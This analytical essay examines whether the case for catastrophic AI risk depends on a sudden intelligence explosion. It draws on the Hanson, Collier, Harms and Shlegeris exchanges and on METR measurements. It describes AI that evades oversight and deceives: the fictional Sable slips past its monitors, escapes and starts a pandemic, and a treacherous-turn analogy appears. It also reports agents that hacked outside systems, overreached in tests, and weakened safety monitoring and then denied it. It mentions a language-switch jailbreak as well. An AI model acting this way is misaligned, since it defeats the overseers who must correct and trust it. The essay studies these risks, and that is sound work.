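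Hanson also answers the worry that human values will lose their share of the universe. He wrote that every generation has had to accept slowly losing control to the next, and he saw no obvious need to make an exception for AI. This part of the disagreement would remain even if everybody agreed about takeoff speed, because it depends on whether people regard AI systems with different values as successors or usurpers.

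### Can the research wait?

In the comments under the reply, Hanson defended waiting by arguing that solving a problem mostly takes total resources, not a particular amount of time. Money saved today can grow and later researchers will know more, so he thought people should be tempted to save their resources for a big push if a warning is likely to come. He wanted a few people to track the problem and tell everyone else if they saw signs of it. He also distrusted calls for more funding from people whose field would receive it.

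Hanson kept to this position. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (Hanson, 2022), he remarked that others in the debate seemed not to have engaged with him for years on whether to wait.

The reply's author answered that having researchers work on something else now doesn't increase the number available later. A funder can save money, but people in the field complained more often of a shortage of talent than of money. Once the warnings were clear, money would be plentiful and adding more would achieve little.

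Others doubted that a late push could make up for lost time. One commenter compared the problem to inventing general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein and fifty Einsteins wouldn't have worked fifty times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, if ten programmers need 20 years to finish a project, finishing it in two would take 10^10 programmers, more than the world's population, because the logarithm would have to be ten times as large. If only total effort mattered, as Hanson assumed, 100 programmers would be enough.

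The same commenter suggested that AI safety might instead need a breakthrough that any of several small teams could make. If each team has the same independent chance of success every year, only the total number of team-years matters. A hundred teams working for two years would then do as well as ten teams working for twenty years, and Hanson would be right. So the case for starting early is strongest for work that has to happen in sequence, such as training experts or developing a theory that later experiments will use.

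The reply's author thought some of the work was extremely slow, because the safest approaches to alignment seemed to require solving hard philosophical problems. That might take a century even if people started at once, so it would be hopeless to start only when a clear warning came ten years ahead. Hanson doubted that solving such problems would help much, and expected to make more progress once people could examine the actual systems.

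A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to examine AI systems. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...*, an essay about AI safety work, argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear earlier in weaker systems. Companies then have commercial reasons to work on them, and an early researcher is more likely to do work that others would have done anyway.

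One commenter similarly argued that early funders should concentrate on foom even if gradual progress were equally likely, because a visible, gradual danger will attract reluctant funders later. This supports Hanson's view that foom provides much of the case for acting early. But it also means that someone who gives foom only a 20 percent chance may still want to spend most of their early effort on it.

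Thorstad adds that if the danger is distant, safety methods developed for today's AI may be irrelevant to later kinds, just as methods for old logic-based systems may be irrelevant to deep learning. Future generations will also know more and be richer, and may have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. These are good reasons to wait if the threat is a century away, but much weaker ones if it may be ten years away. We can't infer from gradual progress alone which of these we face.

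In the exchange, Hanson said human-level AI "isn't remotely close". Christiano had estimated a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 percent chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. He reasoned that automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that only a huge, foom-like lump of innovation could change things so soon.

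That confidence now looks misplaced. By 2025, when MacAskill changed his mind, years of scaling by several companies had produced AI models that did fairly well on tests of machine-learning research. Hanson had also said that people could do "lots of useful work on concrete variations" once they saw the form of the relevant systems. If the dangerous systems turn out to resemble today's models, his own argument now favours starting that work, even without foom.

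### Would a lower estimate change anyone's plans?

In the invented example, an 18 percent chance of catastrophe may justify the same action as a 38 percent chance. A research programme that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it by 3.8 percentage points at the higher estimate and 1.8 points at the lower one. If a government would pay the programme's cost for a reduction of half a point, it should fund the programme at either estimate.

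The AI programme's ranking could still change. If the same money would reduce some other existential risk by 2.5 points, it would be better spent on AI at a 38 percent estimate of AI risk, but on the other risk at 18 percent. The case for the most drastic policies also depends on the estimate. Someone as certain of disaster as Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares has little to lose by stopping advanced AI altogether, whereas someone at 18 percent also has to consider what people would lose by never having it. So a person can honestly keep recommending safety research after their estimate falls a lot, but they would need to reconsider claims that AI matters more than everything else or that only a complete halt is enough.

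A participant in an online question session Garfinkel held in 2020 was thinking of writing a defence of "sudden emergence", the view that AI will advance in a jump rather than through gradual, distributed progress. He asked what would change if the essay tripled everybody's confidence in that view. Garfinkel called the question one of the biggest cruxes. He thought such a shift should have a large effect on people's overall concern, and he expected it to influence careers, research and donations, though he couldn't say exactly how.

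The participant thought that tripling people's confidence in sudden emergence shouldn't change what they did by more than about 10 percent. People also have to consider what they are good at, how neglected a problem is and whether they can make progress on it. Some work is also useful however AI develops. He said he would probably keep his research topic even if his confidence in sudden emergence fell by two-thirds.

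They could both be right. In the invented example, raising the chance of a jump from 20 percent to 60 percent raises the total risk from 18 to 34 percent. Someone should be much more worried at the higher risk, but a researcher well suited to AI safety might sensibly do the same work in either case.

Belief in a sudden arrival of AGI and overall worry about AI may have declined together in the years before 2020. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel recalled a time when many effective altruists concerned with the long-term future thought that the risk was very high and that AGI would probably arrive soon and suddenly. Some wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful. He thought that over the next three years people became less confident that AGI would arrive suddenly or very soon, and the mood became less gloomy.

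Another researcher mostly didn't recognize this description. Few people he knew had made major changes to their views since 2017, and he thought newcomers with different views explained more of the shift. Shah said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's, and someone suggested that the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe might have differed. All of them were relying on memory, and even accurate memories wouldn't let us separate the effect of dropping the jump from the effect of expecting AI later.

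So few people were working on AI safety and governance in 2017 that Garfinkel thought the amount of money and talent going into them might have been about right, even if the beliefs behind it were badly calibrated. He still thought people should be nervous if they had made the right decisions for the wrong reasons.

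## Does the strong claim come back? The dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky never softened his conclusion. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers in which they argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. They hardly mention an intelligence explosion, so the book is a good test of whether someone can drop that premise and still be almost certain of disaster.

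### The argument and the story of Sable

The argument, which Jakub Kraus (2025) outlines in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and nothing in physics rules it out, so somebody will eventually succeed.
2. Engineers don't write a modern AI line by line. They "grow" it by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave.
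3. Training an AI to succeed also gives it something like wants, in the way that a chess program acts as if it wants to win. These may be nothing like what its developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream.
4. Keeping people alive is not the most efficient way to achieve strange goals. A superintelligence that had such goals would get rid of us, and we would lose the fight.
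5. Humanity has only one chance to align a superintelligence, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and that governments should agree to stop the research leading to it.

Steps 3 and 4 closely resemble Bostrom's premises about goals and resources, which never depended on how quickly AI improves. Step 5 is the one-chance claim, which in Bostrom's version relied on a sudden jump.

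Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, has found a way to make it more capable by running it on many processors in parallel, and it reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of English. One night the engineers leave it thinking for sixteen hours. Its thoughts drift into something like a new language, so the alarms that Galvanic trained on its old thoughts don't go off, and Sable finds a way around its training against escaping. It later steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. Sable improves itself into a true superintelligence only after humanity has lost control.

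### Collier's charge and Harms's answer

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025). She worries about superintelligent AI herself, but she thought Yudkowsky and Soares had left out the premise their case most needed. They give fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never explain why they expect it.

Collier argued that two parts of the book's argument do not hold without fast takeoff. The first is the claim that people will have only one chance to align AI. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she argued, they will have more than one. The second is the certainty that every current plan must fail. That requires future AI to be so different from today's that studying today's models is no help, and most people in the field expect enough continuity for their work to be useful. Yudkowsky had seen an earlier version of her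 review and replied that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff. Collier reported his reply and said she disagreed.

She also complained that new facts about AI never seem to change the conclusion. In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would build AI by hand, and he expected it to end up with alien values. He no longer describes AI as built by hand, but he still expects the same result.

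Max Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that MIRI had talked about a rapid intelligence explosion since its early days, and he thought one was at least somewhat likely. But he denied that the case for danger depended on it. He took a list of the book's main points from another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, and went through it asking which ones needed an explosion:

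- Superintelligence is possible, and it will arrive eventually. This holds at any speed.
- AI minds are alien and opaque. Slow progress might give people time to learn how to align them, Harms conceded, but the minds would still be alien and opaque.
- Training an AI to be nice doesn't reliably make it nice, and nearly any goal gives it a reason to want power. Neither claim mentions speed.
- Humanity has one chance. Harms guessed that this was where Collier thought an explosion was necessary, and he answered it separately.

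He then pointed to the story, in which Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written Sable as an AI that can't improve itself much until after it has won, to show that they didn't need strong self-improvement. They had also allowed for thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right moment to act together, so Collier was wrong to say that the danger had to come from a single system.

Harms also disputed her history. As he remembered it, Yudkowsky's old worry was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to design a process that would find them. That worry applies to hand-built AI, and a similar one applies to trained AI. If his memory is right, the argument survived the shift to training because it never depended on AI being built by hand. That answers the suspicion that Yudkowsky keeps replacing his premises, but it makes the argument harder to test, because evidence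 about how people build AI can do little to weaken it.

Harms wins the narrower dispute about the intelligence explosion. Most of the premises don't need one, and the story doesn't contain one until humanity has already lost. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a round-up of reviews, saying that Collier was arguing with a phantom. But Collier's better objection is that the book still needs a discontinuity, which can be much smaller than an intelligence explosion.

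### How big a jump does Sable make?

In a reply to Harms's post, Clara Collier admitted that she should have been more careful. Her drafts had tried to distinguish foom, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but she had published the most extreme wording, which she now called inaccurate. She revised her criticism but still held that the story makes no sense without a radical discontinuity between Sable and earlier AIs. She wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and takes over the world within months.

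Another commenter checked this against the text and found mistakes. In the book, AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, so the desire isn't new. And Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, designed the system to reason in numbers. Collier accepted the correction about the engineers, but pointed out that Sable also develops a further way of thinking that nobody planned and its developers can't read. A third participant thought this was enough for her point to hold, since a single change both makes Sable more capable and breaks the oversight tools.

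In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI instead called the story a soft takeoff, in which AI stalls at around human level. He said the sixteen-hour run was based on OpenAI's o3 model, which had recently thought at great length about a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI and done much better than its predecessors. Bensinger argued that AI regularly advances in steps of that size, and that they form a smooth curve when viewed over a longer period.

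Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a more practical objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He argued that a real company would probably increase the number of parallel processors in stages, if only for engineering reasons, whereas Galvanic makes one massive increase. He didn't think gradual increases would save a company as careless as he expected real ones to be.

A commenter under his review explained why stages might not be enough. Suppose a company tests Sable on 20,000 processors and then on 200,000, and worrying behaviour first appears at 40,000. By the larger run, Sable may already be clever enough to hide it. We can add some invented numbers to see whether smaller steps would help. If Sable learns to hide its plans at 100,000 processors, a company that doubles the number each time has two chances to notice the behaviour, at 40,000 and 80,000. But if the behaviour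 appears at 45,000 and Sable learns to hide it at 75,000, doubling misses the warning too.

In both cases Sable's ability could grow smoothly. Whether anyone gets a warning depends on how long an AI stays dangerous enough to misbehave but too clumsy to hide it, compared with the size of the company's steps. Carlsmith had raised the same doubt about clumsy attempts to seize power. So the story needs oversight to fail fairly abruptly, but that can happen without intelligence rising abruptly. Collier came close to saying this later in the exchange, when she called it a discontinuity story because the AI's abilities must beat the safeguards after a certain point.

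That might happen, but Yudkowsky and Soares give little reason to think it must. They describe the safeguards as "clever tricks" and the AI's abilities as deep. Collier objected that this wording assumes the outcome. Her critic replied that the book has a better argument, a list of many occasions when developers thought a safeguard would work and it didn't. For example, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users found that asking in Portuguese helped get around the training. The list is good evidence that safeguards often fail the first time. But developers could usually repair these failures afterwards, so the list is weaker evidence that the last safeguard will fail too.

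Kraus also found it implausible that the rest of the world changes so little in the story when AI has come so far. By the time Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, no meaningful AI regulations exist, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out.

### One chance, with or without a jump

Harms was puzzled that anyone could think gradual progress gives people more than one shot. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid spotted late. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, all of it relevant, but they still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. He explained that "it" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Catching a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails would teach people something, but would not give them experience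 with an AI that can succeed.

Collier replied that this was true by definition, because it assumed an AI that could take over the world. She doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such stories would need many slow experiments, however clever the AI was. The intelligence needed for a takeover also depends on how people respond, including people working with other AIs. She expected a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but couldn't defeat humanity alone.

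Another commenter rejected the idea that there would be a single "it". Suppose people gradually learned to produce genetically enhanced children. Eventually the enhanced people would be better than everyone else at everything, and they would hold more and more of the best jobs and most of the wealth. But nobody could name the day someone built "the superhuman". If AI systems take on responsibility just as gradually, people can release imperfect ones, watch them fail and fix the next version.

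Someone else replied that the argument is about control, not a level of intelligence. There is a critical try if a failure would at some point be too big to contain. A critic can deny that this point will come, or say that people will be much better prepared when it does. This seems to me the clearest statement of the disagreement, because it shows that Harms's argument needs a threshold in power, which gradual progress can cross.

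Bensinger's example of such a threshold is a ruler who gives his general one new soldier a day and feels safe because the army grows so slowly. If the palace has a thousand guards, the general may behave perfectly for a thousand days. The ruler learns little from the general's good behaviour on day 900, because a disloyal general would have behaved just as well. The general need not change at all on the day he attacks. Since this treacherous turn involves no jump in ability, Harms and Bensinger can defend the claim that there is only one chance without assuming an intelligence explosion.

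But it doesn't show that the ruler is doomed. The general may misjudge the guards and attack too early, or his officers may talk. Other generals may stay loyal. A student pilot also has only one first solo landing, and could die if it goes badly, yet most students land safely because they have practised with an instructor. Having only one chance makes failure more serious, but how likely failure is depends on how well the practice carries over to the real attempt.

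Bensinger thought practice would help with AI, but nowhere near enough. He objected when critics said that Yudkowsky considers present research irrelevant, because Yudkowsky's actual claim is that it is insufficient. He compared a slower takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also doubted that slightly superhuman AIs could solve alignment for us, because he thought they would be stumped, be confidently wrong, lead researchers nowhere, or have their own reasons not to help.

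MacAskill's review had attacked this part of the book for skipping over the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, which he thought was crucial. During that period, he argued, people could use huge amounts of AI labour to align the next, slightly better generation, which could help align the one after it, and they would learn what the first superintelligences would be like. Yudkowsky held that a gradual ramp-up would help little because people would still have to pass the final test on the first try or die. MacAskill called this misguided. When Bensinger said that current work was insufficient, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, given the AI help and extra time that researchers might have.

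Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence after testing weaker AIs to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus, too, couldn't see why they expected a "clean break" between AI that is safe to study and AI that is lethal, unless they assumed that intelligence would jump once it passed some threshold. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question on an online forum, notes that several reviewers had run into the same problem. If the first superintelligence is only a little better than the AIs before it, alignment that was good enough for them might be good enough for it, or need only small adjustments.

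Mowshowitz gave a more modest defence. He argued that the progress people now call slow is still fast enough that humanity effectively gets one chance, although it gets plenty of clear warnings first and is ignoring them. This is a prediction about companies and governments. It could well be true, but it is much closer to Carlsmith's argument than to the claim that no one could succeed.

### Certainty, and the condition in the title

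Collier also said in her first comment to Harms that she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, a point she felt readers had missed. She thought there was a strong argument that gradual progress might bring safety, though she didn't think it guaranteed it, and that a book claiming certain doom had to answer that argument. Without a discontinuity, she found the case "maybe plausible" but couldn't see how it was certain.

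A reply that appears to be from Harms agreed that the book doesn't establish certainty. Whoever wrote it hoped the book would persuade people that superintelligence was extremely dangerous, but would find it odd if a reader with ordinary doubts finished it as confident as Yudkowsky. Harms had already written that he and others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

A defender of the book could say its title only means that we will die if someone builds superintelligence with the alignment techniques we have now. In the same reply, the writer called this a "motte argument" and dismissed it as dumb, because what matters is how good the techniques will be when somebody builds superintelligence.

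Shlegeris thought the book itself moved between the two readings. Yudkowsky and Soares often state the condition about current techniques, he wrote, but they also often state or imply that everyone dies without it. He had a lot of sympathy for the conditional claim and a "huge problem" with equivocating between the two. He could see two ways to get from one to the other:

| | If AI changes little before superintelligence | If AI changes a lot first |
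|---|---|---|
| Starting claim | Superintelligence built today would kill everyone | Superintelligence built today would kill everyone |
| Extra premise | The world will look much the same when somebody builds it | The world will look very different, but the differences won't help |
| Conclusion | Everyone will die | Everyone will die |

The left-hand argument works only if superintelligence arrives very soon, or if AI jumps to it so quickly that weaker AI has no time to matter. Shlegeris had used this argument about five years earlier, just before he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He didn't think Yudkowsky and Soares were using it, since they take no position on timing. That left the right-hand argument, and he said the book contains almost no support for its extra premise. He expected many opportunities to lower the risk before superintelligence arrives.

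That is a clear example of someone dropping the jump and changing his conclusion to match. He was willing to defend the weaker claim that survival is unclear, that none of the reasons for hope is airtight, and that companies are not on track to justify confidence in their systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also openly offered a more moderate version of the pessimistic case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Moderates who are open about this are easier to argue with, because critics know which claim they are defending.

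The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares is only partly fair. They never gave up their strong conclusion, so in that sense they aren't bringing it back. Years before the book, Yudkowsky wrote that survival was unattainable. The conditional version of the claim is also a poor motte, because hardly anyone outside the field would find it modest. But Shlegeris has identified a real ambiguity. A defender who answered objections about future research by pointing to the words "current techniques", and then told the public that everyone will die, would be doing what Shackel described. The person who replied, apparently Harms, refuses to do this.

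A charge against the wider movement has more support, since plenty of moderates recommended the book. Collier mentions Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz, who were both less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, and she suspected that people welcomed anything that drew attention to AI risk. Shackel worried that respectable members of a school can give cover to its bolder ones. That is hard to say of these moderates, who mostly stated their disagreement in the same reviews. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* spells out the condition in the book's title and adds "probably" before "dies". Shlegeris recommended the book while rejecting its thesis, and later found it annoying that he had to keep explaining this.

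### Does the ban need near-certainty?

Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips available in 2024 without international monitoring. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost roughly $240,000, at about $30,000 each. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips. The wider treaty would monitor powerful AI chips around the world and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

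Collier thought the tiny limit followed from the old beliefs about self-improvement, because an AI that rewrites its own code would hardly need more chips. Harms had never heard Yudkowsky say that computing power would be irrelevant, and if it were, counting chips would achieve very little. Ordinary progress in algorithms can explain a low limit better. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 50,000 chips today and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. After eight years, even without an intelligence explosion, the same run needs 50,000/3⁸, or fewer than eight chips. The limit could be higher if the treaty also stopped research on better algorithms.

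A serious risk may be enough to justify a halt. Collier warned that the policy would "tank the global economy", while Harms answered that people could keep using today's AI and would mainly give up future gains. Those gains could still be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt delays medical advances by 20 years and that these would have prevented 15 million deaths a year. The delay would then lead to 300 million deaths. If the halt removes nine-tenths of a 20 percent chance that all 8.3 billion people die, it saves about 1.5 billion lives in expectation. The expected lives saved would equal the lives lost if the risk were about 4 percent. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, so on his estimate a halt could either save or lose lives on balance, though a takeover might not kill everyone.

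That assumes the halt happens and works. Whether to campaign for it also depends on what else people could do. If a campaign for the halt has a 5 percent chance of success and the halt would remove 90 percent of the risk, the campaign removes 4.5 percent of the risk on average. A campaign for modest measures, such as better monitoring inside companies, might have a 50 percent chance of success. It would do equally well if those measures removed 9 percent of the risk. The comparison is the same whether the total risk is 20 percent or 95 percent.

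Near-certainty of extinction also supports the ban in another way. Someone who expects a 95 percent chance of extinction even after companies adopt every modest measure must think those measures remove at most 5 percent of the risk, which makes the ban the better campaign in this example. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent might think modest measures would halve it, and would then have good reason to work on those. To prefer the ban, they would need to show separately that modest measures hardly work. The dispute about whether early practice carries over to superintelligence therefore matters more for policy than the dispute about an intelligence explosion.

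Bensinger came close to saying that the case for the policy doesn't depend on the claim in the book's title. In a conversation he published with Shlegeris, he said MIRI cared far more about whether people accept monitoring and the value of a slowdown than about whether they think the risk is 20 to 50 percent or much worse. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims were the main ones for deciding what to do. But he said Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre their book on a much stronger claim, and reviewers could reasonably respond to that claim.

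Monitoring is the easiest part to support without the stronger claim. Wildeford's summary suggests that readers who don't accept an immediate halt support building the ability to pause later if the evidence gets worse. MacAskill supported having that option and said that compute monitoring gave society more ways to intervene, but he objected to the book's overall plan. He thought the plan might concentrate AI development in too few hands or make people give up. He remembered trying to persuade a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, believed that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it.

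Bensinger answered that calling a policy unlikely can help make it less likely. He wrote that if a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, you would get your family off it. The comparison is persuasive when staying on the ground is an option and nobody can make the plane safer before it leaves. MacAskill thought developers could still do a great deal to make AI safer. He accepted that it would be consistent to put the risk at 10 percent and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he didn't know anyone who held that view.

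## What each version predicted and what happened

Whether practice on weaker AI carries over to stronger AI is partly an empirical question, and by late 2026 there was some evidence. The explosion-based argument implies that AI will go from weak to superhuman very quickly, so years spent around human level would count strongly against it. The gradual argument rules out large breaks from the trend in capabilities. Gradualists disagree about what happens along the way. Garfinkel expected small failures to appear early and get fixed, whereas Carlsmith and Christiano worried that the fixes might only hide the problem.

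### From the village idiot to Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they mostly compare humans with one another, putting the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point because they have nearly the same brain. An AI that moved along this scale at a steady speed would take a long time to reach the village idiot and would then pass Einstein almost at once, so onlookers would mistake its steady progress for a jump.

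The intelligence explosion version rules out a long period in which AI is better than some people and worse than others, and there have been several such periods. Chess programs played like amateurs in the late 1960s and did not beat the world champion until 1997. Language models could write passable paragraphs in 2020. Six years later, in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, they still fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

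Yudkowsky could reply that he was talking about general intelligence, and that a chess program has none. He could also say that an AI that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at choosing a research question isn't between the idiot and Einstein, because its abilities don't fit on one line. That seems right, but it weakens his original picture, which depended on the line. The short gap has been a poor forecast of how AI would approach human level. It might still describe what happens once AI's weakest skills catch up.

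### The olympiad forecast

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano held a long series of written discussions about takeoff and looked for a disagreement they could settle soon. This was surprisingly hard, because Yudkowsky's view implied little about the years before the end. Christiano's view was more definite. He argued that many people work on something when it is obviously valuable, and that in a crowded, well-funded field most progress comes in small steps. He would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task people cared about. But he made clear that he was predicting continuous performance, not that AI would be safe or even that the risk would emerge gradually.

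They did find one question on which their odds differed. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

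Yudkowsky won, but not by much. Both men had thought a gold medal was unlikely. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16 percent, against Christiano's 8 percent, the likelihood ratio is 2. An observer who gave the two men's views even odds beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, and one who favoured Christiano's by 4 to 1 should still favour it by 2 to 1. Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests, and in 2025 neither model solved it.

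The medal is also better evidence of when AI became good at mathematics than of how it got there, because an AI could reach gold after years of steady improvement or after a sudden leap. In this case, a Google DeepMind system had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, so there was a visible step on the way.

Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal, which would mean he had lost, might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from about 30 percent to about 50, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and less on smooth scaling. This was a reasonable update, since a likelihood ratio of 2 takes 30 percent to 46 percent. It would leave him undecided, and one contest can't justify much more than that.

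### Smooth, accelerating or jumpy?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds about half the time.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an update from early 2026, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. METR still found exponential growth on some capabilities in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America.

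A steeper trend can greatly shorten the warning time without any jump. Suppose AI can do a day's work and becomes dangerous when it can do a working year's, about 250 times as much. Getting there takes 4.6 years at the old rate, but 2.4 years if the amount of work AI can do grows tenfold each year.

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data, which provided a second measurement. METR estimated that scores on AECI, a benchmark index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also estimated that capabilities more broadly were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained much of the change, but had no decisive evidence.

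| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | About 3 times longer each year | About 10 times longer each year | Smooth, then steeper |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | Baseline | About 1.9 times the baseline | Accelerating |
| Anthropic's index, public models only | Baseline | Arguably unchanged, apart from one step | Possibly a jump |
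| Judgement tasks | No long record | Below human level | Lagging |

The third row is unusual because the pattern depends on which models are counted. Someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding the unreleased models to the graph shows a steady acceleration instead. Christiano described this illusion in 2021, writing that when a big private project works quietly for a while, its staff see gradual progress and everyone else sees a discontinuity.

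That supports Christiano's view of the technology, but it is less comforting for anyone outside the company. A government that first learns about a model on the day of its release faces a sudden jump in capabilities, even if the company saw gradual progress internally.

These measurements have serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. "Twice as fast" also depends on how the designers of an index spaced its points. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how many times better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

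Progress looks smooth but accelerating on tasks that a computer can check, and slower on tasks that need judgement. There has been no overnight leap of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2008. Gradualists who expected the old trend to continue were also wrong. An intelligence explosion that builds up gradually would also begin with this kind of acceleration.

### Did the small failures come first?

In his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump at less than 10 percent, a figure he called somewhat made-up. He argued that if progress was gradual, people would see AI systems "mess up" in ways that did not destroy the world before any system could do something worse. He likewise expected mild deception to appear before more serious deception. A simulated robot hand had already learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only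 appeared to be touching the object.

Lempel asked whether AI might avoid lying until it was confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel doubted this, and pointed out that children lie a lot even though adults often catch them. He said that even if AI systems got away with 90 percent of their lies, people would catch some of the lies once there were enough systems. He is right if each lie has an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, since the chance of catching at least one in 44 is then 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or 99 percent. But the lies may not be independent, because thousands of copies of one model have the same abilities, and a lie that fools the overseers once may fool them every time.

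The failures did happen, and Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, while being tested. ABC News reported a later disclosure that an agent had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was involved in a similar incident. Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of the 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). There are now enough cases that METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots them by how far the agent overreached and how deceptive it was.

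Garfinkel deserves credit for this half of his prediction. The incidents are evidence against the strictest version of the treacherous turn, in which every AI behaves perfectly until it can win, but not against Carlsmith's view, since he also expected some clumsy attempts first. Most of the incidents look more like an agent pursuing its assigned task too hard than one with a secret plan. OpenAI thought excessive persistence might explain the monitoring cases, but it had no explanation that satisfied it.

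But Garfinkel also expected that gradual progress would make people less likely to be caught off guard, and here the record is worse. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack surprised OpenAI's officials. Anthropic had a similar problem with four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was wrong because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this incident happened in January 2026 and that Anthropic found it in August, seven months later, which was too late for it to be much use as a warning.

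### Did anyone correct them?

Second, Garfinkel expected people to learn from these failures by trial and error. He thought some techniques would stop working as AI improved and developers would adjust them. If capabilities grew continuously, he would be surprised if safety methods did not carry over fairly smoothly. He also expected people to have AI tools to help check other AI systems.

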